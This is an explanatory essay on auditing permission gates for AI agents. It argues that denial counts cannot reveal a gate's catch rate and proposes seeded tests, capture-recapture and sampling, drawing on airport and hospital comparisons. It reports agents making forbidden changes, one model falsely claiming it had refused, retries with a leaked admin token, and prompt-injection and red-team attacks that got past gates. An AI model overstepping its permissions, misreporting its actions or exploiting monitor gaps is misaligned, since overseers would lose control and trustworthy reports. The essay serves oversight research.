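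Every outside email the firm's agent sent in a quarter might have had approval. Or the agent might also have sent one unapproved email to a stranger, which the harness left out of the log. The log would be the same in either case, so it can't support the claim that no unapproved email went out. Signatures and checkpoints don't change this, because they cover only the entries the firm submitted, which don't include the extra email. In Zhao's constructed case, the agent's log is signed, verifies correctly and lists three outside emails, while the mail gateway's record lists four.

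Contradicting the claim takes far less evidence than supporting it, which requires records that would have revealed any violation. A single outside email is enough if a complete log of approvals contains no approval for it, even if other records are missing. But a contradiction can also depend on completeness. In another part of the case, a storage migration has destroyed an hour of the approvals log, and Zhao returns "undecidable" for an email from that hour because its approval might have been in the lost portion.

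These proofs are short and follow closely from the assumptions. They give necessary but not sufficient conditions for support, and Zhao hasn't tested the method on real records. The proofs are mainly useful for showing which assumptions an auditor is relying on, and one of those assumptions is a problem for denials.

### Why denials are harder to check than sent emails

Zhao's case concerns emails that left the firm, whereas a denial log is supposed to show that the agent requested certain emails and the gate refused them. Zhao doesn't analyze such claims, so the argument below is an inference from the paper's model, not one of its results.

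When an email is sent, the mail server records the delivery and the recipient has the message. If the firm's log contained an invented email, comparing it with the mail server's records would expose it. A blocked email leaves no trace in either place, so the person at hale@example.net has no way to confirm or dispute that the gate stopped a draft contract on 6 May. Someone could invent a denial by adding a single line to the log file, and the same comparison would not expose it, because a real denial would also leave no delivery record.

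Removing a denial is just as hard to detect, because the mail server lists only the emails that went out. Its log would expose a deleted entry for a delivered email, but not the deletion of thirty denials from an afternoon when the agent kept trying to send out a client's accounts.

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is reasonable for Zhao's purpose, because a firm has little reason to make up an email that it would then have to justify. The assumption is much less reasonable for denials, which make the gate look active and useful. A firm that wants to reassure a client could gain from adding false denials, and so could the gate's vendor. Mistakes can also produce false denials, for example if a harness writes "denied" whenever the gate fails to answer in time, or if entries from a trial run end up in the live log.

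Without that assumption, the reasoning about identical records applies to each entry. The agent may have asked to send the draft contract and been refused by the gate, or it may never have asked and somebody added the line. The firm's log and the mail server's log would be the same in both cases, so a sound rule that uses only those logs can't return "supported" for the claim that this denial took place, or for the total of 400.

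The experiments in *Hearsay* also suggest that false denials could be hard to detect. Claude had reason to doubt the invented test report because the record lacked the output a real test would have produced. A denied email produces no output, so an invented denial would have no such obvious gap. Copies of genuine denials might be even harder to catch, since every attempt to reuse genuine text got past the original rules.

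An outside checkpoint helps somewhat, because it limits when anyone could have invented an entry. If the hash that the client received on Friday 8 May covers the denial of 6 May, somebody had written that entry by then. The firm could not have added it in June, after a leak, to suggest that the gate had been working in May, but it could still have invented it in the week of 6 May.

### Matching a request with a missing effect

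Corroborating a denial requires an outside record of the request. For the denial on 6 May, a ledger of the messages between the harness and the model would contain the model's reply from about 15:40, including a call to the email tool with the address and the name of the draft contract. The harness's next message to the model would normally contain the refusal, as SWE-agent's did. The mail server should have no record of a matching delivery.

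Together, the ledger and the mail server show, without relying on the firm's denial log, that the agent tried to send this email and that it didn't go out. They don't show why, since a network fault or a crash in the email tool would have the same result. To establish the reason, an auditor still needs the gate's own entry and the refusal in the next message, though that refusal is only what the harness sent to the model.

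| Outside ledger | Firm's denial log | Mail server | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Denial | No delivery | Corroborated denial |
| Request | Denial | Delivery | The block failed, or the entry is false |
| Request | No entry | No delivery | Missing denial, or the email failed for another reason |
| Request | No entry | Delivery | Email that went out, to check against the policy |
| No request | Denial | No delivery | Invented denial, or a request that bypassed the ledger |

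Researchers have already tried parts of this check. Zhou ran four scripted denials through the real Claude Code and Codex software, looked for the result each blocked action would have produced, and found none. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) turns the same idea into a formal rule that no event that follows from a denial may have any effect. If an agent's order to buy shares is denied and the record later contains a change to its trading account on the same branch, a program can detect the violation.

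The program can apply the rule only to recorded events, so an unrecorded change would not count as a violation. Rhodes and Kang assume that a firm has set up its systems to record every change, which cryptography can't guarantee. To support this assumption, they give only one component the credentials needed to make changes. At the firm, only the component behind the gate could then log in to the mail server. If the log showed no delivery, that would be good evidence that no email was sent, but it would not show whether a file had been posted to a public web page.

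The log must also be kept by someone other than the party under examination, and which party is under examination depends on the question. In *aiAuthZ*, the gate runs on a different machine from the agent, and the agent's machine holds neither the keys nor the policy. The gate's log is therefore a fairly independent source if a client wants to know what the agent tried to do. If the client wants to know whether the gate works, the company running the gate is under examination, and its log needs support from another source.

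The model provider's copies are a promising source of that support, because the provider has no obvious interest in how many emails the firm's gate blocks. An auditor could pick some of the 400 denials and ask the provider for the model replies that led to them. But Dai and colleagues collected their copies within 24 hours, and an auditor who arrives after the quarter ends might find that the replies are no longer available.

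The service an agent calls could also refuse the request itself. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each service sign a receipt for the call, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. A service that turns down a request can mark the receipt "denied", and so vouch for the denial. The firm's gate stops an email before any outside service receives it, so the draft contract would have no such receipt. A service could also collude with the agent's operator, and whoever runs the public log could return only ten of twenty receipts without failing any check. Services have little reason to take part, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

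## What the number of denials can and cannot show

Suppose the firm has dealt with these problems and the gate made exactly the 400 denials in the log. A reviewer compares each denied email with the approvals and finds that 80 of the denials were correct. The other 320 stopped emails that the policy permits. The client still wants to know the catch rate, which is 80 divided by the number of prohibited emails the agent tried to send, but nobody knows how many it tried to send.

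### One count, two unknowns

Let *a* be the average number of prohibited emails the agent attempts in a quarter, and *r* the gate's catch rate. If attempts occur independently of one another, their number in any one quarter follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of scattered events, with mean *a*. The gate blocks each attempt with probability *r*. For the log to contain *d* correct denials, the agent must have made some number *n* of attempts and the gate must have blocked exactly *d* of them. Adding up the probabilities for every *n* from *d* upwards gives

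P(d) = Σ [e^(−a) a^n / n!] × [n! / (d! (n−d)!)] × r^d (1−r)^(n−d) = e^(−ar) (ar)^d / d!

The *n*! cancels, the terms for the missed attempts add up to e^(a(1−r)), and the result is another Poisson distribution, with mean *ar*. This distribution depends only on the product of the two unknowns, so doubling the average number of attempts and halving the share the gate catches would leave the probability of every possible count unchanged.

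A count of 80 puts the product somewhere between about 63 and 100, with 95% confidence. It doesn't narrow down *r* at all.

| Prohibited attempts | Catch rate | Correct denials | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 80 | 0 |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 800 | 10% | 80 | 720 |
| 8,000 | 1% | 80 | 7,920 |

A longer log would give a more precise estimate of the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that the control denies each one, but it would not separate the two. Ecologists have the same problem with records of plants that people happened to notice. In *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014) studied eucalypts in southeastern Australia, where the number of records in an area depends on how many trees grow there and how likely anyone is to record one. They show that if trees were twice as common and half as likely to be recorded,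 the records would have the same distribution, however many people collected. They estimate that a tree was about 10,000 times more likely to be recorded near Sydney than in the most rugged inland areas. To address the problem, they added data from planned surveys, in which someone visits a plot and looks for everything in it.

Standard statistical fitting can hide the problem. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) point out in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that when the total is a fixed unknown number, the best fit to a single count is always that nothing was missed. For example, 80 attempts and a perfect gate always produce 80 denials, while 100 attempts and an 80% catch rate produce exactly 80 only about one time in ten. The same holds for any count, because a perfect gate facing that many attempts is certain to produce it.

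The number of attempts and the catch rate can sometimes be separated, but only with extra knowledge. *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* (2026) proves that this is possible if events occur at a constant rate and the chance of detecting them follows a particular S-shaped curve in some measured factor. Suppose the agent attempted equally many prohibited emails of every length, and the gate caught longer emails more reliably, along such a curve. The count of denials would level off among the longest emails as the catch rate approached 100%, and the firm could work out both the number of attempts and the catch rate. But it would have to know beforehand what shape the curve had and that the attempts were constant across lengths, and these assumptions are hard to justify without having seen the misses.

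### The share of denials that were correct

In the example, 20% of denials were warranted. This figure is useful to staff whose emails keep getting blocked, but it isn't a catch rate, and it is the same in every row of the table. It also depends on how often the agent attempts prohibited actions. If the agent made 10 prohibited attempts instead of 100, a gate with an 80% catch rate would make about 8 warranted denials alongside the 320 false ones, and the warranted share would drop to about 2% even though the gate hadn't changed.

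False denials can account for most of a log. Anthropic ran its gate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and reports that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, 200,000 permitted emails would produce 800 false denials, twice the number in the firm's whole log, even if the agent never attempted anything prohibited. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a denial. False denials alone would produce that figure if each session contained 26 checked calls and each call had a 0.4% chance of being wrongly denied. Gusto's session lengths and error rate may well differ, but the published 10% doesn't rule out that all of its denials were false.

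Anthropic's figures also show that the number of denials only loosely tracks the catch rate. Its gate has a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone would block 8.5% of harmless calls and catch 93% of the real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With the slower check added, those rates fall to 0.4% and 83%. On ordinary traffic, where nearly all calls are harmless, the full gate would therefore log about a twentieth as many denials as the filter alone, while its catch rate would be only ten percentage points lower.

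### When the log is empty

If next quarter's log contains no denials, the agent may have attempted nothing prohibited, the gate may have blocked requests without logging them, or there may have been no working gate.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents small programming jobs with a forbidden shortcut available, such as an old route into a service that the documentation marked "do not use". In 90 runs, a gate between the agent and a mock service was set to block requests on a fixed list. The agents made 11 forbidden requests, spread over 5 of these runs, and the gate blocked every one. All five runs used OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The gate recorded no denials for the other two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, because they never made a forbidden request.

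A count of zero can also come from a scoring error. Dhuri's gate logged all 11 blocks, but the scoring code missed them because it read outcomes from the mock service's request log, which blocked requests never reached. Dhuri had to recover the blocks from the run records. Another 45 runs had no gate. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of them, and the service itself refused 3. The denial count for these 45 runs would have been zero, even though they were the only ones of the 135 in which forbidden requests got through.

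Even if the log is complete and the gate was running, a quarter with no correct denials is weak evidence about the catch rate. By the formula above, such a quarter has probability e^(−ar), which falls below 5% once *a* times *r* exceeds 3. An empty quarter therefore suggests that the product is below about 3. That is consistent with a perfect gate facing two attempts, but also with a gate that catches 1% of 200 attempts.

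Entries for allowed requests help separate the explanations. If the log lists 200,000 requests marked "allowed", the gate was receiving traffic and writing records. It might still be approving everything, which a seeded test would quickly reveal.

Denial counts are better for detecting that something has changed than for measuring how well the gate works. A week with no denials is more informative when earlier weeks had many. The firm's 80 correct denials average about six a week, and if they occurred independently at that rate, a week with none would happen by chance about once in 470 weeks. Such weeks are more likely than that because agents retry, so denials come in bursts. Still, a sudden stop in denials is a good reason to check whether someone has disconnected the gate.

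### Checking a sample of allowed emails

The firm can do the equivalent of a planned survey by examining some of the emails the gate let through. Suppose a reviewer draws 300 at random from the 199,600 and finds no violations. If a share *p* of the allowed emails were violations, the chance of a clean sample would be (1−p)^300, which equals 5% when *p* is 0.99%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that violations make up less than about 1% of allowed emails. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on an event's rate at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without the event, which here is also 1%.

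This bound still allows about 1,980 missed violations in the quarter. With the 80 correct denials, that would make 2,060 attempts and a catch rate of about 4%.

A clean sample is some evidence that the gate works. If the gate caught 80% of attempts and missed 20 prohibited emails, a sample of 300 would be clean 97% of the time. If it caught 10% and missed 720, the sample would be clean 34% of the time, so the gate would still pass about one quarterly check in three. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after a clean sample, favour the better gate by nearly three to one.

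The figure of 1,980 is also not an estimate of what the gate missed. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make these effects look more common than they are. Regulatory guidance still recommends it over calculating frequencies from the reports that doctors and patients choose to send in. Like denials, those reports cover only the cases that were noticed, out of an unknown total.

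To rule out a catch rate below 80%, the firm has to show that the gate missed no more than 20 emails, or about 0.01% of those it allowed. The rule of three puts the required sample at nearly 30,000 emails with no violations among them. That is about 15% of all the allowed emails, a large enough share that the rule overstates the sample needed. If there were 21 missed violations, the chance that a sample of size *n* would contain none of them is roughly (1 − *n*/199,600)^21, which falls to 5% at about 26,500 emails. At two minutes each, reading them would take almost 900 hours.

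The firm can get a much higher lower bound on the catch rate by sampling only emails to outside addresses, since its policy restricts no others. Suppose 20,000 of the allowed emails went outside. Finding no violations in a sample of 300 of these would put the catch rate above 29% instead of 4%, and finding none in about 2,700 would be enough to rule out a rate below 80%. This works only if the firm can identify outside emails correctly. If an internal address automatically forwards to a client's competitor, emails sent to it would be wrongly left out of the sample.

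All of these figures assume that the reviewer recognises every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no harmful events. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* had 30 reviewers judge whether patients had suffered harm from their care, and estimated that they recognised 65% of the true cases on average, with individual reviewers ranging from 6% to 93%. If the firm's reviewer also recognised 65%, a clean sample of 300 would be compatible with about 3,050 missed violations and a catch rate below 3%. The firm's reviewer would probably do better, because checking an address against a list is easier than judging a medical case. However, it may be hard to tell whether an attachment is the version that staff approved.

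### Adding a second detector

The firm could also search for violations by another method and see how many the gate had caught. Suppose a detector reads a copy of every email request, blocked or not, and finds 50 that a person confirms were prohibited. The gate blocked 40 of them. If the 50 are typical of all prohibited requests, the gate's catch rate is 80%. Its 80 correct denials are then 80% of all prohibited requests, so the agent made about 100.

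This is capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals and epidemiologists use to count cases of disease. The estimated total is the number found by one source times the number found by the other, divided by the number found by both: 80 × 50 / 40 = 100. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version with a small correction, which gives 99.8 for the firm, with a 95% interval of about 90 to 109. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* divides the reported cases by the estimated total to find the share that the reporting system caught, as the firm would divide 80 by 100.

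The interval allows for chance but not for the more serious possibility that the 50 are atypical. Suppose the agent made 800 prohibited requests. In 100 of them it sent a file to an obviously unapproved address, and the gate caught 80% of these and the detector 50%, independently of each other. In the other 700 it sent an altered version of an approved file, and neither system caught any of these. The gate would find 80, the detector 50 and both 40, as before. The estimate would still be 100, because it covers only the kind of request that both systems can catch, but the gate's real catch rate would be 10%.

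Anthropic's study of 1,053 dangerous commands can be used to check capture-recapture against a known total. The gate blocked 937 of the commands. Human testers had approved 800 of those, so the gate also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused. Capture-recapture on these numbers estimates a total of 978, with a 95% interval of about 947 to 1,008, which is below the true total. The estimate implies that 35 commands got past both the gate and the testers, when 110 did, and that the gate caught 96% of the commands, when it caught 89%. The estimate is too low because the commands that people refused were also easier than average for the gate to catch.

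The same worry applies to Anthropic's 52 real cases of overstepping, because somebody had noticed all of them. The gate caught 83% of these cases, but if people mostly notice the conspicuous ones, it would catch a smaller share of the rest.

If the firm designed the second detector to find what the gate misses, the two would overlap less than independent systems, and the formula could also overestimate the number of attempts and underestimate the catch rate. But two detectors that read the same email and check the same list of approvals are more likely to miss the same attempts.

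A third source helps to detect this. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three, because with only two there is no way to tell whether they depend on each other. But Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show that even with more sources, an estimate still needs an assumption about the cases that none of them found, and that assumption can't be tested with the data. Models that fit the observed overlaps equally well can give totals that differ by any amount. They advise against publishing an estimate unless the assumption can be justified on other grounds. The firm would have to explain why an email that fools the gate is no more likely than any other to fool the detector.

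Neither a sample nor a second detector counts actions outside the data it covers. The reviewer samples emails the gate allowed, and the detector checks requests to the email tool. If the agent sent a file from a script or posted it on a public web page, both methods would miss it, and their results would be the same however often this happened.

### What a run of successes can prove

The denial at 15:40 on 6 May shows that the gate was running then and could block that request. The gate may still miss most of the requests it should deny. A gate that catches only 1% of them has a 63% chance of making at least one correct denial in 100 such requests.

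Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how likely software is to keep running without failure, given how long it has already done so. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the software will run for a further time *t* after a failure-free period *t*₀ is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand. On this basis, an observer would have to watch for a billion hours to have an even chance of a billion more without failure. An observer can claim more only by starting with a strong belief that the software is reliable, and that belief needs separate evidence.

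Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion by calculating how long tests would take. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers should expect to wait more than a million years for a single failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can process them quickly, because a tester can compress years of use into a short time. In their example, a system that receives one input a month needed 16 days of testing. A gate is more like this system than like a flight computer, because prohibited requests are rare and many gates answer in milliseconds.

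The firm also doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. If it knew that the agent had made 300 prohibited requests and the gate had blocked all of them, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 1%, which might be good enough for email.

Later work examines how much an assessor can claim without assuming precise prior beliefs. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describe combining a prior probability that the software has no faults with a record of failure-free operation. Conservative Bayesian inference, as explained in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), then considers every set of prior beliefs consistent with what the assessor is willing to state, and gives the least favourable result. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability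 Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive such worst-case probabilities for future failure-free operation.

Prior confidence that a gate is free of faults can considerably raise the probability that it will keep working. Suppose an assessor thinks it 50% likely that a gate is free of faults, then learns that it has handled *n* prohibited requests without a miss. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty gate would have done the same. The probability that the gate handles another *n* without a miss is then at least (1 + *x*²)/(1 + *x*), which is never lower than about 83%, however often the assessor thinks a faulty gate would fail. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who has no prior opinion, would put the probability at only 50%.

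This reply depends on whether the gate could plausibly be free of faults. A gate that compares an address with a short list might be, though Commey's broker was also a small program and turned out to have eight flaws. For a gate that relies on a language model's judgement, such as Anthropic's, a 50% prior probability of having no faults would be indefensible, because tests have already shown that it misses some dangerous commands.

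The larger obstacle for the firm is that all of this work relies on somebody noticing failures. Littlewood and Strigini also distinguish systems that run continuously from those that act only when something else goes wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Engineers measure the second kind by how often it fails when needed. A gate needs to stop an action only when the agent requests something prohibited, so the many thousands of harmless emails that passed through are no evidence that it can stop violations.

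The 80 correct denials are cases where the gate was needed and worked, but they are in the log because it worked. One of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas gives the expected chance of success after *n* successes in *n* trials as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Treating the 80 denials as 80 successes in 80 trials would give 81/82, or 98.8%, even for the gate that had missed 720 prohibited requests. Using the formula requires the number of trials, which the firm would know only if it had submitted the prohibited requests itself.

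## Testing the control with known violations

Ordinary traffic gives the firm only a rough idea of how many prohibited emails its agent tried to send last quarter. But the firm can run a seeded test, in which it makes the attempts itself and so knows how many there were.

### Running a test

The tester first chooses which kinds of violation to try. For the firm's policy, these might be an email to an unapproved address, an email to an approved client with an unapproved file, and an email with a file altered after approval. The files should be dummies and the addresses should belong to the firm, so that nobody is harmed if the control fails to block an email.

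The test requests must take the same path as real ones. A tester who runs a copy of the gate on a laptop can learn whether the rules are right, but not whether the live harness sends email requests to the gate. Timing can matter too if the gate refers doubtful cases to people. In the study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic found that people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's block rate stayed flat.

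For each request, the tester records the decision, the deciding rule and the policy version, then checks the mail server and the receiving mailbox for a delivery. An empty mailbox is good evidence only if the mailbox works, so the tester should first send it a permitted email and confirm that it arrives.

Dhuri's experiment with coding agents includes a small example of such a check. In one run, an agent tried seven times to use a forbidden function, with several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate logged all seven denials, and the service behind it logged none of the requests. That run produced seven of the experiment's 11 blocks, so counting each retry as a separate trial would overstate how much the experiment covered.

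The test also needs permitted requests that look like violations, because a gate that denied everything would also block every prohibited email. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) describes automated checks in live use that always fire, and others that never do.

### What 60 blocks out of 60 can show

Suppose the tester submits 20 requests of each kind, and the gate blocks all 60. The calculation used earlier for a clean sample of allowed emails gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 4.9%. If the gate missed one of the 60, that limit would rise to 7.7%. If the tester submitted 300 requests and the gate blocked them all, the limit would be about 1%.

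If the gate catches at least 95.1% of prohibited emails, the firm's 80 correct denials imply at most about 84 attempts, and so at most about four missed violations. Random variation in the count of 80 adds some uncertainty, but this estimate is still much more useful than the log alone, which was compatible with 7,920 misses.

The estimate is valid only if the agent's real violations resemble the test cases. If the agent mostly sends altered versions of approved files, only 20 of the 60 tests are relevant, and although the control blocked all 20, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%. If the agent mostly does something the tester never tried, such as sending files from a script, the test puts no limit on the miss rate.

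Repeating a test case adds less information than trying a new one. A gate that applies fixed rules gives the same answer to the same request every time, so 60 copies of one email amount to a single trial. An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the agent reads, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the gate on. These attempts amount to somewhere between 72 and 720 independent trials. If all 720 were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If the ten runs of each injection always turned out alike, the limit would be 4.1%.

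This result is also very weak evidence about the gate, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts. The result could easily have been zero even if the gate did nothing.

### Airports

Interception counts and covert test results are both public for airport security, though rarely for the same years. In 2015, US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners found 2,653 firearms in carry-on bags, according to Federal News Network's *TSA finds 20 percent more firearms in carry-on bags* (2016). A reader who saw only that count might have concluded that screening was improving.

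The same year, ABC News reported on tests in which Department of Homeland Security staff posed as passengers and tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints. Screeners failed 67 of the 70 tests, a catch rate of about 4% (95% interval about 1% to 12%). In testimony to Congress, the department's Inspector General, Roth (2015), described failures of technology, procedure and human judgement, with consistent results at every airport. He said the tests covered the whole checkpoint under real conditions and found "layers of security simply missing".

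The testers were trying to beat the system, and screeners missed most of what they tried to get through. One tester set off an alarm and still got through because the pat-down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. A pistol left in a bag is presumably much easier to find, so screeners may still have found most of the guns in ordinary luggage. It would therefore be a mistake to divide 2,653 by 4% and conclude that passengers had brought about 66,000 guns.

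The firearm count has since more than doubled, to 6,737 in 2023 and 6,678 in 2024 (TSA, 2025). More passengers carrying guns, better screening or both could explain the increase. Newer covert tests might help show which, but the government keeps their failure rates secret. The department's Office of Inspector General reported weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures but published no rates (DHS OIG, 2017). In November 2017, ABC News reported that screeners had failed roughly 80% of those tests.

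The latest public findings are even less specific. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a November 2025 Inspector General's report that identified serious vulnerabilities at checkpoints nationwide. The department restricted one key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, and by March 2026 TSA had not formally responded to the recommendations. The public therefore gets a new interception count each year but no official failure rate to compare it with.

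TSA still uses interceptions to defend its record. *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026) reports that when Newsweek asked TSA about its effectiveness, the agency cited a knife in a toothpaste tube and a smoke grenade in a jar of peanut butter. Jeffrey Price, an aviation professor interviewed in the article, instead defends screening as a deterrent. Hijackings of US airlines fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after universal screening began. Screening probably wasn't the only cause, but Price's point is fair because neither interception counts nor covert tests measure attacks that nobody attempted. Price also wants more recent testing, because equipment and procedures have changed since the older results.

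### Hospital prescribing software

Hospitals run a more open version of the same test. When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software should warn of dangers such as an allergy or an excessive dose. In *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, David Classen and colleagues used a test in which hospital staff enter orders for made-up patients and record which ones trigger a warning. The average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018, so the software still missed about a third of the unsafe orders on average. In 2018, hospitals averaged 86% on basic checks but 46% on more advanced ones, such as whether a drug suited the patient's diagnosis.

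A hospital's own count of warnings could not have revealed this, because it depends on how many dangerous orders doctors write. The seeded test gives every hospital comparable orders, so results can be compared between hospitals and across years. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the test to compare one medication database as its makers designed it with the versions that hospitals run. The firm could do the same by submitting its 60 emails to both a fresh copy of the gate and the live one. Any difference would suggest a fault in the installation rather than in the rules.

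The hospital test counts warnings, which doctors can override, so a high score doesn't show that the hospital prevented the harm. Similarly, a gate's decision to deny an email doesn't show that the email wasn't sent.

### Why one trial per task misses damage

A tester can also ask the agent to do something that would break the policy. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) shows why a single trial of this kind is unreliable. Khurdi ran nine models on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems, for a total of 2,128 runs. Each run started with a fresh database, and afterwards a program compared it with its original state and counted any irreversible change outside the scope of the task as damage.

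One task involved a rule similar to the firm's approval rule. The agent had to reopen an incident, which was allowed, and advance a system change that needed a review board's approval. The database contained no such approval, so the agent should have stopped there. Models from all six families caused damage on this task. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the nine models, did so in 5 of 32 runs. But no model caused damage in every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs.

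An audit that ran each task once would therefore often find nothing. Khurdi calculated that, across the 13 combinations of model and task that had produced damage during development, a single run would be clean 80% of the time on average. On three models kept out of the design work, the average was 57.5%, but this came from only five combinations, and Khurdi had set a minimum of eight beforehand. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the approval task, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and an auditor would need about 18 runs to get the chance of seeing no damage below 5%.

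These percentages show that one clean run is weak evidence. They don't measure how often agents cause damage at work, because Khurdi wrote the tasks to produce intermittent failures. If the firm's tester asks the agent once to send an unapproved file and it doesn't try, the gate has nothing to block, so the tester learns nothing about its catch rate and only a little about the agent. Khurdi concludes that protection has to operate on every run, at the moment of the irreversible action, as a gate does.

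The experiment also shows why a tester should check the effects independently. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and then reported that it had refused. Someone reading only the transcripts would have scored these runs as safe refusals. The behavior was mostly confined to this model, although Khurdi had expected it to be common. DeepSeek V3.2 did it in one of its four damaging runs, and GPT-OSS 120B did it in none of its 12.

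Even a check of the database can miss damage if it is too narrow. For the approval task, the benchmark that Khurdi built on checked whether the incident had reopened and whether the change had moved forward. The three held-out models caused damage in 20 runs of this task. In 18 of these, they altered something else, such as the change's description or closing notes, and the benchmark counted all 18 as successes. The firm's tester could make the same mistake if the agent sent the file to another address and the tester checked only the mailbox named in the test request.

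### Published error rates for one gate

Anthropic has published unusually detailed error rates for the gate in Claude Code's auto mode, where a model approves actions in place of the user. The intervals below use the exact binomial method. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Anthropic's percentages and sample sizes.

| Test | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
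| Real calls wrongly blocked | About 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real cases of overstepping missed | 9 of 52 | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 57 of 1,000 | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| Dangerous commands missed in the study with paid testers | 116 of 1,053 | 11% | 9% to 13% |

The real cases are the most relevant to everyday use, but with only 52 of them, the gate could be missing between one in twelve and nearly one in three. The larger samples give narrower intervals, but the 5.7% and 11% intervals don't overlap, and neither includes 17%. Later changes to the gate may explain part of the difference, since the study with paid testers came after the other tests, but the choice of cases probably matters more. The artificial leaks include sending sensitive data to an outside website, which is wrong in almost any context. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined,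 the gate identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might have asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes without authorising it to overwrite the shared history.

A test full of ambiguous permissions should therefore produce many more misses, and the stress test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* did. It deliberately placed targets the agent was allowed to act on next to similar ones that were off limits. Of 142 unauthorised actions, 115 went ahead, a miss rate of 81%. The system also blocked 22 of 111 authorised actions.

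Some of those misses never reached the model that decides whether to allow an action, because Claude Code saves time by letting agents edit files inside the user's project without consulting it. Among the actions that did reach the model, the miss rate was 70%. The 81% is therefore the miss rate for the whole system on hard cases, while Anthropic's 17% is the rate for the model alone on cases that somebody had noticed during real work. Neither rate can be assumed to hold for another user's traffic.

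Other gates of this type may do no better. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* cites an audit in which a model-based gate on a deployed agent caught only about 18% of the cases it should have.

### Cases the designers foresaw

A weakness of seeded tests is that people tend to test for violations they have already thought of. If the same engineers write the gate's rules and the test emails, a clean result may show only that they were consistent. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) drew its test requests from templates, up to 10,000 for each category. With no false alarms in 10,000 requests, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 0.04%, but the paper acknowledges that this result covers only the kinds of content the test's designers had in mind. A second test used content from ten language models to see how the gate handled material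 it had not been tuned for.

Test cases can also come from real incidents. For the hospital test, experts based the unsafe orders on prescriptions that had seriously harmed or killed patients, according to *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*. This ensures that the cases represent serious dangers, but it leaves out any danger that nobody traced back to a prescription.

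Outside testers can also keep some cases secret. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's gate and shared some of the attacks that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the gate, Apollo tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On that set, the new gate caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and secret attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the 7%.

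None of this removes the problem completely, since no test can include a violation that neither the designers nor the attackers thought of. But a denial log also lacks the violations nobody anticipated, and it doesn't show how many other violations were attempted.

### When the test gives itself away

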